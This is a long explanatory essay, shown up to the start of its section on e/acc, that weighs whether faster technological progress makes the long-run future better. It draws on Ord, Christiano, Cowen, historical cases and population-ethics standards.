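# Whether Faster Technological Progress Makes the Long-Run Future Better

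## The claim that progress tracks value, and the terms needed to test it

Technological progress is the growth of what people can make and do, through inventions that work better, cost less or open up something new. For roughly two centuries it has accompanied longer lives and higher incomes, and many people naturally conclude that faster progress would make the future better. Anyone judging a research subsidy, looser permitting rules or a moratorium relies on that conclusion or its denial. The conclusion may be fairly safe for the next twenty years, but it is much less certain over centuries and millennia.

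Governments and companies now face such proposals about artificial intelligence. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had asked the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. *Slow Down AI?* (Asianet Newsable) reported that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and President Trump rejected any significant slowing, arguing that the United States could not give up its lead over China. The underlying question is older than AI, and most of the argument about it concerns technology in general.

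### The claim, its friends and its doubters

The strongest form of the claim starts from the observation that life has got better as science and technology advanced, so a line plotting quality of life against time rises, despite some dips. If a burst of effort now put everything a year ahead of schedule, the whole line would shift a year to the left. People in 2100 would then live as well as people would otherwise have lived in 2101, and the same would hold for later years as long as the line kept rising. *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, presents this as the standard story within economics. Good things would come sooner, but the main benefit is that life would be better at nearly every later date, so the claim does not depend on impatience.

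The claim is associated mainly with progress studies, a movement that took its name from a 2019 article in *The Atlantic* by Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen has also made an ethical case for maximising sustainable growth. His blog post about the article, *We need a new science of progress* (Marginal Revolution, 2019), reproduces their definition of progress as the advances in science, technology, the economy, culture and organisation that have transformed daily life and raised living standards over roughly the last two centuries. Collison and Cowen wanted a field that would study progress, with the deeper goal of speeding it up.

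Under that definition, progress means whatever raised living standards, so the claim that progress raised them is true by definition and there is nothing to test. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, avoids this problem in *What is progress?* by distinguishing two meanings of the word. Progress in capabilities is a growing ability to do whatever people decide to do, while progress in outcomes is movement towards what is good. He then explicitly states the premise that connects them, which is that gains in capabilities do, on the whole, lead to gains in outcomes. The claim that progress tracks value is worth arguing about only if "progress" means capabilities and that premise needs to be supported.

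The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen holds the boldest version of this claim. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that "everything good is downstream of growth". He argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology, and that technology is the only lasting source because developed societies are shrinking and resource use has sharp limits. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of the value it creates, leaving nearly all of the benefit to everyone else. On this view, delaying technology harms people, and Andreessen counts "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the bad ideas he wants to defeat.

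Crawford's Roots of Progress book, *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, is more guarded. It defends science, technology and industry as good because they promote human well-being, and explicitly not as good in themselves. Crawford thinks people in the nineteenth century made two large mistakes about progress, by believing that it was inevitable and that moral improvement would always keep pace with material improvement. He argues that people have to steer progress.

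Most of the doubters discussed here are longtermists, who take the possible length of humanity's future seriously when deciding what to do now. Many of them come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. They mostly accept that technological progress has improved human lives so far. In *Progress studies vs. longtermist EA*, Max_Daniel (2021) writes that longtermists and people in progress studies both regard the Industrial Revolution as an enormous gain for human well-being. Longtermists also emphasize the invention of nuclear weapons, which first gave humanity the means to destroy itself. People in progress studies worry that progress will stop, while longtermists worry more that people will mismanage it.

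The disagreement is partly about temperament and partly about fact. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* is an exchange of letters between Collier and Crawford, in which Crawford suggests that effective altruists expect rapid progress to continue whatever anyone does, while people in progress studies see it as fragile. Inventive periods before the Industrial Revolution were short-lived. If he is right that progress is fragile, a policy that looks like a small delay could do much more damage than its supporters intend.

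Ord objects that the shifting line in the standard story goes on forever, but humanity will not. If a fixed outside event ends humanity, such as the sun burning out, getting a year ahead adds a year at the high end of the line. If some future invention ends it, getting a year ahead also brings the end a year closer. Ord concludes that historians could document every gain of the past two centuries and still have no evidence on whether faster progress is good in the long run. He does not conclude that it is bad. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different reply to the historical argument. He expects quality of life to level off eventually, so an earlier start changes little in the very long run.

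None of this applies to the weaker claim that progress is better than no progress at all, as Ord says in the Forethought essay. A person can believe that permanent stagnation would be a disaster and still be unsure whether next year's technology should arrive this year.

### Indicator, lever, target

A proxy is something easy to observe that stands in for something important that is hard to observe. Human Progress' *What is progress?* adopts the psychologist Steven Pinker's list of preferences most people share, such as life over death, health over sickness and peace over war. Statisticians can measure much of this directly, so nobody needs technology as a proxy for how people are doing today. But nobody can survey the people of the year 2500, so it is tempting to use the speed of invention, which is visible now, as a proxy for how good their lives will be.

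People use proxies in three ways. An indicator is something we read to learn how things are going. A lever is something we push to make things go better. A target is something we try to get as much of as possible.

The queue outside a restaurant works as an indicator of good food, since a visitor to a strange town who picks the place with the longest queue will usually eat well. It is useless as a lever for improving the food. If the owner pays twenty strangers to stand outside, the food stays the same, because the queue is a result of good cooking. As a target, the queue does harm. An owner who wants the longest possible queue can remove half the tables and slow the kitchen down, which leaves guests waiting an hour for cold food. Visitors eventually learn to ignore the queue, so it stops working as an indicator too.

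That indicator broke down in the way Goodhart's law describes. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in the 1970s, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Long queues went with good food while nobody was trying to lengthen the queues, but anyone who does try will use the easiest methods, which have little to do with food.

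Technology causes some of the improvements that accompany it. Vaccines, for example, prevent disease. Faster technological progress may therefore improve people's lives, but Crawford's premise that capabilities lead to outcomes is a causal claim, and it needs more support than an upward historical trend. Speeding up progress is worthwhile only if doing so brings more good than harm, counting effects that have not happened yet. The same inventions could raise living standards for two hundred years while bringing a catastrophe closer throughout that time.

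All three uses appear in the manifesto. Andreessen takes falling prices as the measure of abundance, calls technology "a lever on the world", and proposes to put intelligence and energy into a feedback loop and "drive them both to infinity". Goodhart's law applies most strongly to this last proposal. A price can fall because a factory has found a better process or because it has started dumping waste in a river, and the harder everyone pushes on price alone, the more factories will pollute. Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology creates, and he can cite the Green Revolution and vaccines. But in each of his cases people were still alive to invent the remedy, while the dispute is about problems that might leave no one to invent one.

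### Trajectory, long-run value and hazard

To go further the argument needs a few exact terms, and most of them come from Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. A trajectory is the path of how good things are at each moment, from now to the end of civilisation. Write v(t) for how good things are at time t, with t = 0 for the present, and τ for the time when civilisation ends. Long-run value is how good the whole trajectory is. In Ord's framework it is the area under the curve:

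V = ∫₀^τ v(t) dt = v̄ × τ

Here v̄ is the average height of the curve, so a future can be better by having a higher average value or by lasting longer. A civilisation that averages 10 units of value a year for 1,000 years produces 10,000 units in total, while one that averages only 2 but lasts 10,000 years produces 20,000. Technology seems the obvious way to raise the average, but people disagree about whether it lengthens or shortens the future. The future could be very long, since Ord notes that a typical species lasts about a million years and that the Earth will stay habitable for roughly another billion years.

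Adding up areas under the curve assumes that value is at least roughly a quantity, and that it can be assigned to particular times, so that the value of one century does not depend on what happened in another. Some ethical theories are incompatible with these assumptions. For instance, someone who cares about the average well-being of everyone who will ever live cannot calculate that average by adding up the value of each century separately. The term "long-run value" therefore allows for other standards and does not specify what the height of the curve measures.

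An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or an equally complete and permanent loss of the value the future could have had. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would count, but a war from which the survivors rebuild would not, however many people it killed.

The hazard rate is the probability of an existential catastrophe per year, given survival so far, and small differences in it compound over time. At a constant hazard rate of 1% a year, civilisation has about a 37% chance of lasting a century (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times) and an expected lifespan of about 100 years. At 0.1%, the chance is about 90% and the expected lifespan about 1,000 years. These figures are illustrative, and a real hazard rate need not stay constant. Dangerous inventions could raise it and protective ones could lower it, so a change in the speed of progress can affect the odds of survival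 as well as the standard of living.

### Advance, rate and direction

"Speeding up progress" can mean three different things, and arguments that work for one often fail for another.

A uniform advance brings every kind of progress forward by the same amount of time and leaves its later pace unchanged. After a one-year advance, laboratories, courts, schools and moral attitudes in 2030 are all as they would otherwise have been in 2031. In symbols, the new curve at time t is the old curve at time t + δ, where δ is the size of the advance. Ord gives farming as a probable historical example. It arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so any people who started it early were most likely bringing forward something that would have happened anyway. Ord thinks a one-year advance might take an effort comparable to a year's work by everyone alive, and that realistic opportunities are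 more like days.

A faster rate means that progress speeds up for some period, which also shortens the gaps between inventions. If society permanently made 101 years' worth of normal progress every 100 years, it would be one year ahead after a century and ten years ahead after a millennium. The phonetic alphabet may be an example of something that raised the rate, since it appeared only once and its main effect may have been to speed up later progress. If the extra speed stops, the lead stops growing and is then only an advance. For example, a society that progressed 10% faster than normal for ten years would end up one year ahead and stay one year ahead afterwards.

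In a comment on Max_Daniel's post, Crawford uses the distinction to answer longtermists who ask why a few hundred years of acceleration should matter to a civilisation that may last for millions of years. He says that the growth rate is what matters. Daniel agrees that it can matter a great deal. After 500 years, an economy growing at 3% has doubled about 21 times and one growing at 2% about 14 times, which makes the first roughly a hundred times larger. But he adds that physical limits must end growth at such rates within thousands of years, if not hundreds. The higher rate makes an enormous difference if a civilisation dies while still growing, but one that survives for a million years reaches much the same limits only somewhat earlier. Over a long enough future, a faster rate therefore starts to look like an advance.

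A change of direction alters which technologies arrive, or in what order. In Collier's example, a society works on vaccines for neglected tropical diseases instead of tools that could help somebody make a bioweapon. The total amount of invention might be the same either way, but the trajectories would be very different. Longtermists particularly favour differential technological development, which means bringing protective technologies forward relative to dangerous ones. Crawford accepts that progress is not one-dimensional and that people should steer it, but he objects on practical grounds that nobody has explained in enough detail how to tell helpful technologies from harmful ones in advance. Without that detail, he argues, calls to steer soon become general calls to slow down.

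Each of the three also has an opposite, so the same terms can describe proposals to delay progress. Real proposals tend to mix them. A one-year pause in a single field is partly a delay and partly a change of direction. It does not delay civilisation as a whole by a year, because every other field carries on and the paused field resumes in a changed world. Supporters of such a pause may care only about the change of direction, while its critics count only the delay.

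### What an assessor has to settle

Someone with a concrete proposal to speed technology up or slow it down has to answer these questions, in this order:

1. What does the record of past progress show, and does it support technology as an indicator, a lever or a target?
2. By which standard is one trajectory better than another?
3. How much would earlier arrival be worth if the chance of survival stayed the same?
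4. Would the change raise or lower that chance?
5. Which technologies would come sooner, and which later?
6. Who or what would drive the progress, whose lives would it improve, and do the lives and aims of machines count?
7. With numbers for all of this, do the gains from a delay exceed its costs?

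## What the record of past progress can show

Statistics on survival and income are the best support for the claim that progress tracks value. Around 1800 about 43% of newborns died before their fifth birthday, according to Our World in Data's *The short history of global living conditions* (2016), and by 2021 only about 4% did. Life expectancy in a given year is the number of years an average newborn would live if that year's death rates stayed the same. In 1800 the global figure was under 30 years, and Our World in Data's *Twice as long* finds no country above 40. The global figure was still only 32 in 1900. Our World in Data's *Life expectancy* puts it at 73 in 2023, higher than the 1950 figure for Norway, which was then the healthiest country in the world. Falling child mortality explains part of this increase, but people of every age can now expect to live longer.

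Extreme poverty also fell steeply. The World Bank currently sets the line at $3 a day, adjusted for inflation and local prices, and Our World in Data's *Share of population living in extreme poverty* explains that the count includes the value of food that families grow for themselves. By an older version of the line, nearly 80% of people were extremely poor in 1820 and fewer than 10% in 2019. By the current line, the World Bank's *Poverty* page counts about 2.3 billion extremely poor people in 1990 and 811 million in 2026. The World Bank's *Extreme Poverty* page warns of significant uncertainty about the early decades and puts the share in 1950 at around 60%, compared with about half in Our World in Data, but an error of ten points would not change the direction of the trend.

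Declines in child mortality and extreme poverty have both slowed since about 2015. UNICEF's *Levels & Trends in Child Mortality* (2026) reports that under-five mortality fell by 3.9% a year between 2000 and 2015 but by only 1.5% a year after that, and that 4.9 million children under five died in 2024. The share of people in extreme poverty has dropped by only three percentage points since 2015, according to the United Nations' *No poverty* page. Progress slowed even though the decade brought mRNA vaccines and very cheap solar power. Our World in Data's *The end of progress against extreme poverty?* (2025) attributes the slowdown in poverty reduction to where the poorest people live. In 1990 most of them lived in countries such as China, India and Indonesia, whose economies then grew very fast. Most now live in economies that have stagnated for a long time, such as Madagascar, where income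 per person is about the same as in 1950.

A good part of the record therefore depends on the spread of inventions, which is separate from invention itself. Our World in Data credits the early health gains less to medicine than to rising prosperity, housing, sanitation, diet and public health measures. Germ theory arrived in the second half of the nineteenth century and led to antibiotics and vaccines. Many of the gains still available need no new invention. UNICEF projects 27.3 million under-five deaths by 2030 on current trends, but 9.9 million if every country reached the average mortality of high-income countries. Existing technology, money and care could therefore save 17.4 million children.

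### Cases where technology and welfare came apart

Farming is the oldest large exception. Most of humanity adopted it over the last 12,000 years and populations grew, yet most researchers think living conditions got worse, according to Wells and Stock (2020), in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*. Populations grew because women had children at shorter intervals, which more than made up for any extra deaths. Wells and Stock suggest that living conditions and population growth diverged because the body must divide limited energy between growth, upkeep, reproduction and defence against infection. Farming brought more calories but a narrower diet, and settled life brought more disease, so people's bodies used more energy for immunity and childbearing and less for growth.

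Skeletons give this some support. Early farmers might have been short because of their genes, so Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (*An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, 2022) used ancient DNA from 167 prehistoric Europeans to correct for that. The early farmers were still shorter than expected, possibly because of poor nutrition or disease. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (*Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, 2016) studied 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and described impaired growth followed by "6000 years of gradual recovery". They caution that the pattern varies by region. Height is also only a rough guide to health, and foragers' lives were hard too. *The evolution of health inequalities in the western world* puts their life expectancy at 20 to 40 years.

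Whether farming was good depends on whom we count and how. Judged by how well the average person lived, farming may have been a loss for thousands of years. If every additional decent life adds value, the larger population could outweigh worse health. If later generations count too, farming looks much better, because industrial society could hardly have existed without it. Someone with excellent data in 4000 BC could reasonably have concluded that progress makes people shorter and sicker, but that conclusion would have been a poor guide to the next six thousand years.

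The cotton gin, which Eli Whitney patented in 1794, separated cotton fibre from seeds far more quickly than people could by hand. It made short-staple cotton profitable across the American South, and planters used enslaved people to grow it. US censuses counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly 4 million in 1860. Natural increase would have raised the number anyway, but the cotton boom made slavery more profitable and spread it westward. Historians estimate that slaveholders and traders forcibly moved about a million people to the new cotton lands. Planters, mill owners and buyers of cheap cloth gained, so the gin can count as a success if we measure only output or average consumption, but it can easily count as a disaster if we give full weight to the enslaved. The machine did not require slavery, and under different laws it could have spared free workers a tedious job.

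Statistics on poverty and life expectancy leave out the animals harmed by industrial farming. Farmers learned in the 1920s that vitamin D would keep chickens alive indoors all year, and later used antibiotics and selective breeding to raise far more birds at far lower cost. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization now records more than 80 billion land animals slaughtered each year, roughly ten times as many as in the early 1960s, and about nine in ten are chickens. Farmed fish may be more numerous still. Cheap meat is mostly a gain if only humans count, but for someone who also counts animals and thinks most of these lives are bad, the same technology has added suffering on an enormous scale. About three chickens are alive at any moment for every person, so giving each bird's welfare even a modest weight can cancel a large human benefit.

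Nuclear weapons differ from the other three cases because most of their possible harm has not happened. The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed well over 100,000 people, but living standards rose in most of the world over the following decades, and some strategists credit nuclear deterrence with preventing another world war. The benefits could therefore outweigh the harms for people who have lived since 1945. The balance looks worse when it includes the people whom a future nuclear war might kill or prevent from being born.

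Living-standards data cannot settle this. If the chance of a full-scale nuclear war had been 1% in every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a 45% chance of avoiding one for eighty years. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been about 92%. Eighty years without such a war are therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so they are weak evidence that the risk was that low. The evidence is weaker still for a catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to record it.

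### Institutions and the sharing of gains

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson draw on cases like the cotton gin to argue against the "productivity bandwagon", their name for the belief that higher productivity automatically raises wages. They think higher productivity raises wages only if two conditions are met. New technology must make an extra worker more valuable to an employer, which it tends to do when it creates new tasks but may not do when it only replaces people. Workers must also have enough power to claim a share of the gains, whether through unions, votes or the chance of a better job elsewhere.

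Acemoglu and Johnson's main historical case is the British Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated in 2009 that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the change partly to technology, since railways created many new kinds of work, and partly to politics, since unions grew stronger, Parliament limited factory hours and extended the vote, and cities built sewers. In their account, industrial technology alone would not have brought the improvement.

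Other economists read the same history differently. Allen's explanation relies on capital and does not require political reform. Early industry needed heavy investment, so profits took a larger share of income for a time, and wages caught up once enough capital had accumulated. Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), argues that unskilled workers gained more from industrialisation than any other group. The timing is also somewhat hard for Acemoglu and Johnson to explain, because wages began to catch up around 1840, when most working men could not vote and unions had little legal protection. Nordhaus's 2% estimate, which Andreessen cites, also suggests that competition passes most of the benefit on to consumers. But Nordhaus studied the United States after 1948, which already had competitive markets, unions and universal schooling, so his figure does not show what happens without them.

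Acemoglu and Johnson are probably right that the gains from technology do not spread automatically, although their account of which institutions spread them in Britain is less secure. Even on Allen's more mechanical account, workers waited about sixty years for those gains, longer than many of them lived. Anyone who proposes to speed up a technology on the grounds that everyone will eventually benefit should say how and when the benefits will reach people.

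### Why the correlation runs out

Paul Christiano argues that even if the optimists are right in all of these disputes, and progress has been good for nearly everyone, this is not evidence about the distant future. In *On progress and prosperity* (2014), he rejects the argument that because progress has gone with better lives in the past, we should expect more progress to bring better lives in the future. He does accept the general form of this reasoning, that when two things have always gone together and we have no idea why, it is sensible to expect them to go together again.

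He first argues that knowing why a correlation held can make the correlation itself irrelevant to predicting what happens next. Someone who comes home to a freezing house might turn the heating up five times and feel better each time. If they knew nothing about heating, this pattern would be a reason to turn it up again. But they know that they felt better because the room was cold, so once it reaches 21 degrees, the five earlier successes are no reason for a sixth turn. Statisticians say that the explanation "screens off" the correlation, meaning that once the explanation is known, the correlation provides no further evidence.

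Christiano then explains progress by two effects of better technology. It improves life at the time, and it helps people develop still better technology later. History clearly shows both effects, and together they account for two centuries of rising living standards, leaving no further connection between progress and goodness to explain.

Christiano then argues that the mechanism has to stop working. He borrows an illustration from the economist Robin Hanson, who imagines growth at 1% of its present rate for 1% of the sun's remaining life. If the present rate is 3% a year and the sun has five billion years left, that means growth of 0.03% a year for 50 million years. The economy would then be larger by a factor of about 10 to the power of 6,500. Our galaxy contains about 10 to the power of 68 atoms, so each atom would have to be worth far more than all of present-day civilisation. Growth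 must therefore slow almost to nothing while civilisation may still have most of its life ahead of it.

Technology eventually reaches saturation, the point beyond which further technology adds little to how good life is. People who live after saturation will have roughly the same technology whether we invent quickly or slowly today, so a head start will make almost no difference to their lives. Christiano imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900 by magic. The years from 1800 to 1900 would have been far more pleasant, but in the long run the same things would have happened a century sooner. The value of a head start depends on how much of the future lies beyond saturation.

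Past progress is not evidence for this view over its rival, because both predict that life improves with technology until saturation. Christiano notes that he could have made the same argument in 1500 and that nothing since then counts against it. Another century of rising life expectancy would not count against it either.

Christiano concludes that anyone who thinks progress has good effects after saturation needs some other mechanism and separate evidence for it, though he does not claim that progress is neutral or harmful in the long run. One such mechanism would be better odds of surviving that long. But Christiano claims that almost all problems that could permanently change human affairs are of our own making. Asteroids and ageing stars also threaten us, but slowly. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases depend on technology, so faster progress brings forward both the danger and the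 means of coping with it, at almost the same rate.

### Objections to Christiano

A commenter on the post replied that the timing of some dangers, such as an asteroid impact, a supervolcano or a visit from hostile aliens, does not depend on how advanced we are. Such events are very rare but will happen eventually, and the level of technology at the time could determine whether humanity survives. A society that had progressed faster would be better prepared.

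Christiano replied that he estimated the combined risk from such natural disasters and aliens at less than 0.01% a year. The commenter thought even this was far from negligible, because progress might continue for a thousand years or more, and 0.01% a year adds up to nearly 10% over a thousand years.

The benefit of speeding up progress by a year depends on the risk in one year, not the total over a thousand years. Suppose humanity would normally take a thousand years to develop the technology that makes it safe from asteroids. With a one-year head start, it gets there after 999 years and avoids one year of exposure, which raises its chance of survival by 0.01 percentage points. The gain would be the same if the process took ten thousand years. Christiano writes that the value of an extra year of progress "is always the per annum doom risk". He adds that society spends vastly more on progress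 in general than on preparing for natural disasters, so money aimed directly at asteroids or food supplies after an eruption should do more good than a general speed-up.

This answer seems right for natural dangers if his estimate is roughly correct, but it is less reassuring about stagnation. Christiano assumes that progress will reach saturation sooner or later, and he points out that technology has advanced more or less continuously for the last thousand years. Crawford's worry that progress is fragile directly challenges that assumption. If a slowdown could become permanent, progress today would affect whether, and not only when, humanity reaches a saturated world.

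The same commenter argued that people have sped progress up before, but that it is hard to find examples of people who deliberately changed its direction and got the result they wanted. Christiano replied that work to improve institutions, human cognition and decision-making had succeeded before and could do so again. When asked for concrete examples from 1800 or 1900, another participant suggested international cooperation and better legal systems, but admitted that specific cases were hard to find. The shortage of examples leaves the case for steering technology incomplete, but it does not repair the argument from history, because even if nobody can steer progress, it does not follow that speeding it up helps.

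### What the record does support

Technological progress has been a good guide to human living standards over generations, but a much poorer one over a single decade or for the world's poorest people, and no guide to the welfare of farmed animals. As a way to improve lives, technology has worked best where the causal chain is well understood, as with vaccines and sanitation, and where people had the money and institutions to use it.

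The historical record does not support making technology a target. The Great Leap Forward, which began in China in 1958, was an attempt to industrialise extremely fast, and steel output was one of its main goals. Peasants left the fields to run backyard furnaces that produced mostly useless metal, while officials reported false harvest figures and the state took grain based on them. Tens of millions of people starved, and life expectancy fell sharply. Recklessly pursuing output is not the same as making technological progress, but a government that tries to maximise progress has to measure it somehow, and it can go wrong in the same way.

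How much the record of past progress can show depends mostly on the time horizon. Christiano says that the conventional argument for progress is accurate, and a dominant consideration, for people who live in the next 100 years and perhaps even the next 500. Tyler Cowen has guessed that advanced civilisation will last only another six or seven hundred years. Someone who agrees with him can rely on the record fairly heavily, but someone who expects civilisation to last millions of years cannot. On either view, a delay leaves people alive now, and their children and grandchildren, worse off, and Christiano, who argues against relying on progress, says he finds this painful to accept.

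## Choosing a standard of long-run value

Two historians can agree on how early farming affected health and population size but disagree about whether it made the world better if they use different standards of value. Similarly, faster technological progress might lead to more people, happier people, a longer-lasting civilisation or a more powerful one, and nobody can say which of these is best without choosing a standard.

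### Four invented futures

The table describes four imaginary futures. Welfare is how well a year goes for the person living it, on a scale where 0 is neither good nor bad, 1 is barely worth having and 10 is wonderful. Energy is the amount a civilisation uses each year, in arbitrary units. In future D, machines spread from star to star and build more machines, but nobody, human or machine, experiences anything.

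| Future | People alive at a time | Welfare per person per year | Years it lasts | Energy use | Total welfare (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 billion | 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| B | 10 billion | 8 | 10,000 | 10 | 800 |
| C | 20 billion | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 200 |
| D | none | none | any number | 1,000 | 0 |

Total welfare is the number of people multiplied by their welfare and by the number of years. By that standard, A is best, followed by B, C and D. By welfare per life, C is best, followed by B and A, if people live equally long in all three. D can't be ranked by this standard because it has no lives to average. By energy use, the order is D, A, C, B.

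Welfare per life ranks A, B and C in the reverse order of the other welfare standard, even though both are meant for people who care only about how well lives go. The future that ranks first by energy use is the only one in which nothing good or bad happens to anyone. The facts about the four futures are already complete, so more information would not remove these disagreements.

A technology might turn B into A, perhaps by making food and housing so cheap that the population grows tenfold while everyone lives much less well. Someone who judges by energy would see a tenfold improvement, someone who judges by total welfare would see a gain of a quarter, and someone who judges by welfare per life would see a loss of seven-eighths. They could agree about what the technology does and still disagree about whether it is progress.

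### Total welfare and welfare per life

The case for total welfare is that a good life is worth having, so adding one makes the world better, other things being equal. Everyone counts the same, whenever they live. The standard also fits Ord's use of the area under a curve to measure the value of the long-run future.

The best-known objection to ranking futures by total welfare is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). However large and happy a population is, a big enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would have a higher total, and so would rank as better. Defenders reply that such lives are, by definition, worth living, and that people are bad at imagining numbers as large as a hundred billion.

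Welfare per life avoids this result and matches how people usually compare countries, since few would call a country better off just because it has more inhabitants. But it has strange results too. If the average is 8, a couple who have a child whose welfare is 7 make the world worse by this standard, even if the child is glad to be alive and nobody else is affected. If the average covers everyone who ever lives, whether they should have the child also depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. And if everyone is in agony at −10, adding people in agony at −9 counts as an improvement.

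For decisions about technology, the average's most important weakness is that it ignores how long civilisation lasts. C would score 10 whether it lasted a thousand years or a hundred. Someone who uses this standard alone has little reason to worry that faster progress might end civilisation early, if life is excellent until then.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe two kinds of compromise in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay for the research group Forethought. One is the critical-level view, which counts only welfare above some positive level and subtracts any shortfall below it. If we set the level at 0.5 a year, A scores 500 trillion, B 750 trillion and C 190 trillion. B overtakes A at any level above about 0.22. At a level of 2, A scores minus 1,000 trillion and falls below D, so a hundred billion people with lives worth living would be worse than a galaxy of unfeeling machines.

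Variable-value views combine total and average welfare. A simple version multiplies average welfare by the square root of the total number of years lived. This gives B 80 points, C about 45 and A about 32. Small changes in the theory can therefore rank any of A, B or C first.

Further work in philosophy may not settle the matter. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; finm is Moorhouse's username), a discussion post summarizing the essay, cites "impossibility theorems", which prove that any theory of how to value populations must violate at least one of a list of principles that each seem obvious.

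### Ceilings on value

On a bounded view, each additional good thing counts for less than the one before, and value approaches a ceiling. For example, if T is total welfare in trillions, we could score a future as T / (T + 100), which can never reach 1. A then scores 0.91, B 0.89, C 0.67 and D 0.

The order is the same as for total welfare, but the gaps are smaller, and this changes which risks are worth taking. Suppose we could either have C for certain or toss a coin between A and extinction. The coin toss is worth 500 in total welfare and C only 200, so we should take the toss. The toss is worth 0.45 on the bounded score and C 0.67, so by that standard we should choose C.

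Bounded views appeal to people who think that adding up welfare leads to reckless gambles. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this worry with a "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live in peace and freedom on a restored Earth, all wonderfully happy and with very little suffering. Judged by total welfare, a gamble with a 99.999% chance of extinction and a 0.001% chance of a near-perfect civilisation spread over many galaxies would be better than this utopia, a conclusion most people find absurd.

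Putting a ceiling on how good the future can be makes it hard to decide how to count suffering. If there is also a limit on how bad things can get, adding enormous amounts of suffering to an already terrible world makes it barely worse. If there is no such limit, a small chance of a very bad future outweighs a large chance of an excellent one, and extinction begins to seem preferable. Nobody has a good argument for setting the ceiling at any particular level, either.

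### Economic growth within rights

Tyler Cowen's standard is much closer to what governments already measure. Cowen's *The Case for the Longer Term* summarises his book *Stubborn Attachments*, in which he commits himself to only two things: sustainable economic growth and absolute human rights. Rights limit what anyone may do for the sake of growth. Within those limits, we should choose whatever raises sustainable growth the most.

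Cowen notes that almost every policy helps some people and hurts others, and that we have no agreed way to weigh the gains against the losses. He argues that the weighing is easy when the difference in wealth is very large. Denmark today, for example, is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930 for virtually everyone. If a much richer society is better for nearly everybody, we can endorse the choices that lead to one.

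Small differences in growth eventually produce large gaps in living standards. Cowen calculates that if the United States had grown one percentage point less each year from 1870 to 1990, its standard of living in 1990 would have equalled Mexico's. With an extra two points of growth a year, a country is three times as rich after about 55 years as it would otherwise have been. Cowen also argues that gains in well-being should not matter less morally just because they are far in the future, so the benefits of compounding growth count nearly in full.

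Cowen wants growth in what he calls Wealth Plus, a broader measure than GDP that also counts leisure, environmental sustainability and social goods. He is a pluralist about value, so he counts creativity, discovery and kinder workplaces as benefits of wealth in their own right. He also insists on respecting rights, which rules out the worst growth in history, such as the cotton boom built on slavery.

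A review published by the Cato Institute objects that we cannot assume people agree on what Wealth Plus contains. It cites Kenneth Arrow's theorem that, under realistic conditions, no method can consistently combine everyone's preferences into a single ranking for society. This is a serious problem for close calls, such as trading a forest for a railway, but less serious for Cowen's main argument, which requires people to agree only about differences as large as the one between 1930 and today.

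In a reply to Cowen, Joshua Kim of Dartmouth College asks why his grandchildren should be even richer. Even with annual growth below 2%, he expects American income per person to rise from about $60,000 to nearly $90,000 by 2050, and he would give up some of that gain to help poorer people now. Cowen answers that wise spending on education also raises growth, so the conflict between growth and helping the poor is smaller than Kim suggests. That is true of education, but it doesn't apply to helping people who will never be more productive.

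Cowen himself names two weak points. Gains may prove temporary, which would leave no lasting benefit to pursue. His standard also gives little guidance on animals, and he admits that growth has often been bad for them.

Another problem is that measuring Wealth Plus already requires a standard of value, since its definition begins "the total amount of value produced over a certain time period" (quoted in Schwarz's 2019 review of the book). In practice people would use GDP with some corrections, which works tolerably for comparing policies over decades. Over longer periods, the standard stops being useful once growth slows, which Christiano argues must happen, though this matters less to Cowen because he does not expect civilisation to last so long. His standard also cannot rank the four futures in the table, because the table gives neither their growth nor their laws, and future A could be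 either a free society or a slave state.

### Energy, entropy and complexity

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev sorted civilisations by the power they use. In the version now most common, a Type I civilisation uses about as much power as its planet receives from its star, a Type II civilisation uses the star's whole output, and a Type III civilisation uses that of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula:

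K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

Here P is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which puts us at roughly 0.73 on the scale. Each whole step up multiplies power by ten billion. Kardashev wanted to know which civilisations astronomers could detect by radio, and was not ranking them by how good they were.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement to advance technology, especially AI, as fast as possible, comes much closer to using energy as a standard of value. Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. Beff Jezos is a pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*).

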